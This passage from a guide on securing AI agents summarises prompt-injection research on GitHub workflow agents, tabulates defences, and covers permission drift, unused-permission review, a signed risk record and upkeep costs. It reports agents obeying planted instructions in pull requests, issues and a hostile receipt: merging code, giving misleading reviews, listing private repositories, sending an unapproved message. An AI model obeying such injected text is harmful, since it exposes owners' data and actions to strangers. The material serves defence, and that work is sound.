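Isbarov and colleagues also compared their live results with three simulated benchmarks on 69 cases. Of the 14 attacks that succeeded live, AgentDojo predicted 4, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted none. The simulators lacked details such as the token that GitHub's standard checkout step leaves on the machine. Simulation can also overstate what an attacker can do. One attack worked five times from the repository owner's account, but GitHub never started the workflow when the researchers tried it from an outsider's account. The person who plants test instructions therefore needs an outsider's account too.

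The researchers then tried several defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request, and checked whether five ordinary review tasks still worked:

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't leave the token on the machine | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files, which include the configuration files, before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
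| All three of these defences | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Accept only trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All three, and only trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

The first defence is a one-line setting, "persist-credentials: false", and had no drawbacks in these tests. The author filter stopped all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders, whom it refuses to serve. Taking away the right to merge stopped the agent from merging code by itself but didn't prevent misleading reviews. With only nine attacks and five tasks, small differences between the rows mean little.

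None of these defences addresses the study's attacks through issues. In one, a stranger's issue led the Cline workflow, running on the small model gpt-4o-mini, to list the owner's private repositories in all five runs. A credential without access to those repositories would have prevented this.

### Why a refused credential counts for more than a low success rate

Lowering an attack's success rate from 10% to 0.1% makes a theft less likely, but an attacker who succeeds can still take the same data, so the maximum capability hasn't changed.

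*GitInject* includes an issue-sorting workflow based on an example Anthropic published. Any user could start it, the agent's tools were unrestricted, and the checkout step left a token the agent could reach. Two attacks failed in all five runs on each of three Claude models, 30 runs in total. Isbarov and colleagues warn that five failures in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43.4%. Even if all 30 runs are treated as independent trials of one attack, the rate could be as high as about 11%. The agent still had its tools and access to the token, so its maximum capability was the same as if every attack had worked.

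If a service refuses a credential for an action, the agent can't take that action, however persuasive the text and whichever model reads it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes this argument about credentials that an agent never receives, and predicts that it will hold as agents become more capable. The argument holds only if no other identity or tool allows the same action, so the operator has to repeat the refused attempt with every identity in the chain.

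### How permissions drift

A tested limit can become wrong without anyone deciding to give the agent more power. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes grants that remain available after conditions change because nobody renews or narrows them.

New or changed tools are one reason the analysis can go out of date. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 MCP servers through 9,273 versions. The average number of tools per server grew, and 54.6% of the original tools had changed or disappeared by the latest version. An operator who approved a server by name could therefore end up with tools nobody had reviewed.

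Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry and found that 40.6% had changed a description or a destination while keeping the same identifiers. Most of these changes were new descriptions, which may be harmless. But 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host, and MCP doesn't notify users who have already installed the server. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of these moves were hostile. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so it doesn't show changes in what the tools do.

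Afsar summarises a measurement that found less change, with only 8.6% of 19,099 servers rewriting their descriptions over 89 days. The two results are closer than they seem, because the servers with new descriptions in Kraishan's data are about 15% of the whole registry, over a period of up to 11 months. The most active 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes in the 89-day data, but *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which reports that measurement, found that re-checking only those servers misses changes elsewhere. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content and also checking every server periodically.

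An unchanged tool can gain access when its surroundings change. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same test calls to a set of tools for weeks. On day 69, a file server still running the same version reported a different list of directories it could open, because someone had changed the machine it ran on. *ProbeID* leaves this out of its count of drifting tools because the server itself hadn't changed. But this kind of change matters as much as a new tool to an operator working out what an agent can reach.

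Agents also inherit access from settings that other people control. *Granite* (2025) explains that every step in a GitHub workflow with no permissions block gets the repository's default permissions, which can include write access to most functions. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found no such block in 71.2% of the workflows it analysed. If an administrator loosens the default to help one workflow, every other workflow that relies on the default gains the same permissions.

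Ownership also lapses, though most of the figures on this come from vendors. In *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by the security company Zenity, only 15% of organisations reported defined owners for more than three-quarters of their agents. Token Security, another vendor, found working credentials in chatbots nobody had ever used. Its chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, told Help Net Security that business users often create such agents outside the normal access reviews.

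A third survey, for the vendor Cequence, had 202 respondents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no excess access, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it. Alger's *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (2026) instead presents the 33% as a share of agents. The survey is weak evidence for either number, though a gap between confidence and checking is plausible.

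Tools for withdrawing permissions are less developed than those for granting them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found almost no mechanisms that revoke permissions during use or let them lapse over time. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that few research systems let users edit or revoke permissions they have already granted, although most of the five commercial agents it examined do. An operator will usually have to rely on expiry dates and each service's settings.

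### Comparing granted and used permissions

One way to find excess permissions is to subtract what the agent has used from what it may do:

U = E \ X

An identity's unused permissions are its effective permissions minus those that appear in the services' logs over some period. An operator should review these in order of the worst effect each could have, starting with the most harmful. For example, an unused right to delete the customer database comes before an unused right to add labels.

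An agent may still need a permission that it hasn't used recently. Suppose the wholesaler's agent needs last year's credit notes for audits that happen at random, on average once a year. A 90-day log has about a 78% chance of containing no audits, and it would have to cover three years for a 95% chance of including one. The wholesaler can still withdraw the standing permission if the agent or a clerk can request it when an audit comes. A permission for emergencies may have to stay, with a written reason and an expiry date.

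Past use doesn't prove that an agent still needs a permission, either. *CreepScope* separates what an agent needs now, what it will need later, what it can reach and what it uses. In its test with a small model, the agent had to send one approved message, after which it received a hostile receipt containing a request for a second. The agent sent the second message in all nine runs where it kept the permission after the step that required it, and in none of the three where the permission ended with that step. Comparing granted permissions with used ones would not have identified this one for removal, because the agent had used it properly.

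The reviewer should also compare the current grant with the original one, as well as with last quarter's. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that individually reasonable additions can add up to far too much access.

### A record that someone can sign

The results should fit on one page that a security leader can understand without reading code. For the sorting agent, with some invented details, it could look like this:

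| Entry | Sorting agent |
|---|---|
| Sources read | Titles and bodies of new issues, which anyone with a GitHub account can write |
| Identities | The GITHUB_TOKEN for one public repository, with permission to write issues, which only the separate job can use. A key for the model, which only a proxy can use |
| Tools | Read the issue that started the run, request one of five labels for it, and request one comment on it of up to 1,000 characters |
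| Outlets | The public comment, GitHub's emails to people who follow the issue, and requests to the model's provider |
| Worst reachable effects | A link to a fake download in the project's name, a serious security fault with the label "question", and model charges of up to $20 a day |
| Accepted remainder | A hostile comment may stay up for one working day, until a maintainer checks. A mislabelled fault may wait a week, until the maintainers read through all new issues |
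| Evidence | Dates and results of the direct and planted-instruction tests |
| Owner | The lead maintainer, by name, and a named deputy |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, when the workflow stops unless the owner renews it |
| Changes that require recalculation | A new source, tool, identity or outlet; wider permissions; a new version of the agent's software; another workflow that reads these issues or reacts to their labels; a new owner |

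Model charges belong on the page because a stranger can cause them even if the agent refuses the stranger's request. In *GitInject*, one oversized pull request cost the owner $0.32 when the model refused and $1.11 when it complied. At the higher price, 18 such requests would use up the $20 limit, and the agent would sort no more issues that day.

The leader signs to accept the remaining risk. If a week's delay for a serious security fault is too long, the maintainers have to read new issues more often or stop relying on the labels.

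### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix (2026) is a similar record for security teams, with one row per workflow. According to SANS, the matrix divides an agent's actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and gives each its own level of autonomy. At the lowest level, a person does all the work. At successively higher levels, the agent gives advice, acts with approval for each action, acts alone within set limits, or acts independently with checks afterwards. Each row also records an accountable person, the point where a person can intervene, the remaining risk, and the events or date that reopen the decision.

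The matrix is better for recording how independently an agent may act, while the one-page record shows more clearly how far an attacker could get. The sorting agent's comment counts as sending, and nobody can recall the emails it triggers, so Zeltser's principle that a person should approve actions that are hard to undo would favour approval for each comment. The one-page record lets the signer accept unattended comments because the worst one would do limited harm, but the signer has to state that harm.

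A team that sorts tools into the five kinds of action can miss a way for data to leave, such as a web fetcher listed under reading. The matrix also covers only workflows whose mistakes could be serious or hard to reverse, so a team might leave out an agent that looks harmless but starts a dangerous chain of actions.

In the matrix, a significant change of model reopens the decision about an agent's autonomy, because the agent earned that autonomy with the previous model. The maximum capability doesn't depend on the model, so a change of model alone requires new planted-instruction tests but no recalculation. An organisation can use both methods, with the one-page record as evidence for a row in the matrix. SANS suggests starting with two or three rows for authority that agents already have.

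### What upkeep costs

The yearly work can be estimated as:

H = n × (r × a + c × b)

Here n is the number of agents, r the number of scheduled reviews a year, a the hours per review, c the number of changes that require recalculation, and b the hours per change. The figures below are assumptions, and an organisation should replace them with its own.

A small organisation might have two agents, each needing two four-hour reviews and four two-hour changes a year. That comes to 32 hours a year, after perhaps two days per agent to prepare the first record. At the same rate, a company with 400 agents would need 6,400 hours a year, or four full-time employees.

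The large company can avoid most of this work by building its agents from standard designs. If 25 designs cover all 400 agents, full reviews of the designs take 400 hours. Renewals and alarms take another hour per agent, which brings the total to 800 hours, or half a full-time post, plus the time to maintain the test scripts. The saving disappears if teams add their own tools to the standard designs. The scripts must still test every agent's credentials, because two agents with the same design can have different permissions.

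False alarms can also use up the saving. If scripts make 50 attempts a night for each of 400 agents, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 20 alarms from 20,000 attempts. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them would take more than 1,200 hours a year. The scripts should therefore retry an attempt that ends in a timeout or other technical fault before alerting anyone, but immediately report any forbidden action that succeeds.

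In the small organisation, the more likely failure is that nobody finds time for the 32 hours. An expiry date that stops the workflow helps, because people will notice when their issues go unsorted. If nobody notices, the maintainers can delete the agent and its credentials.
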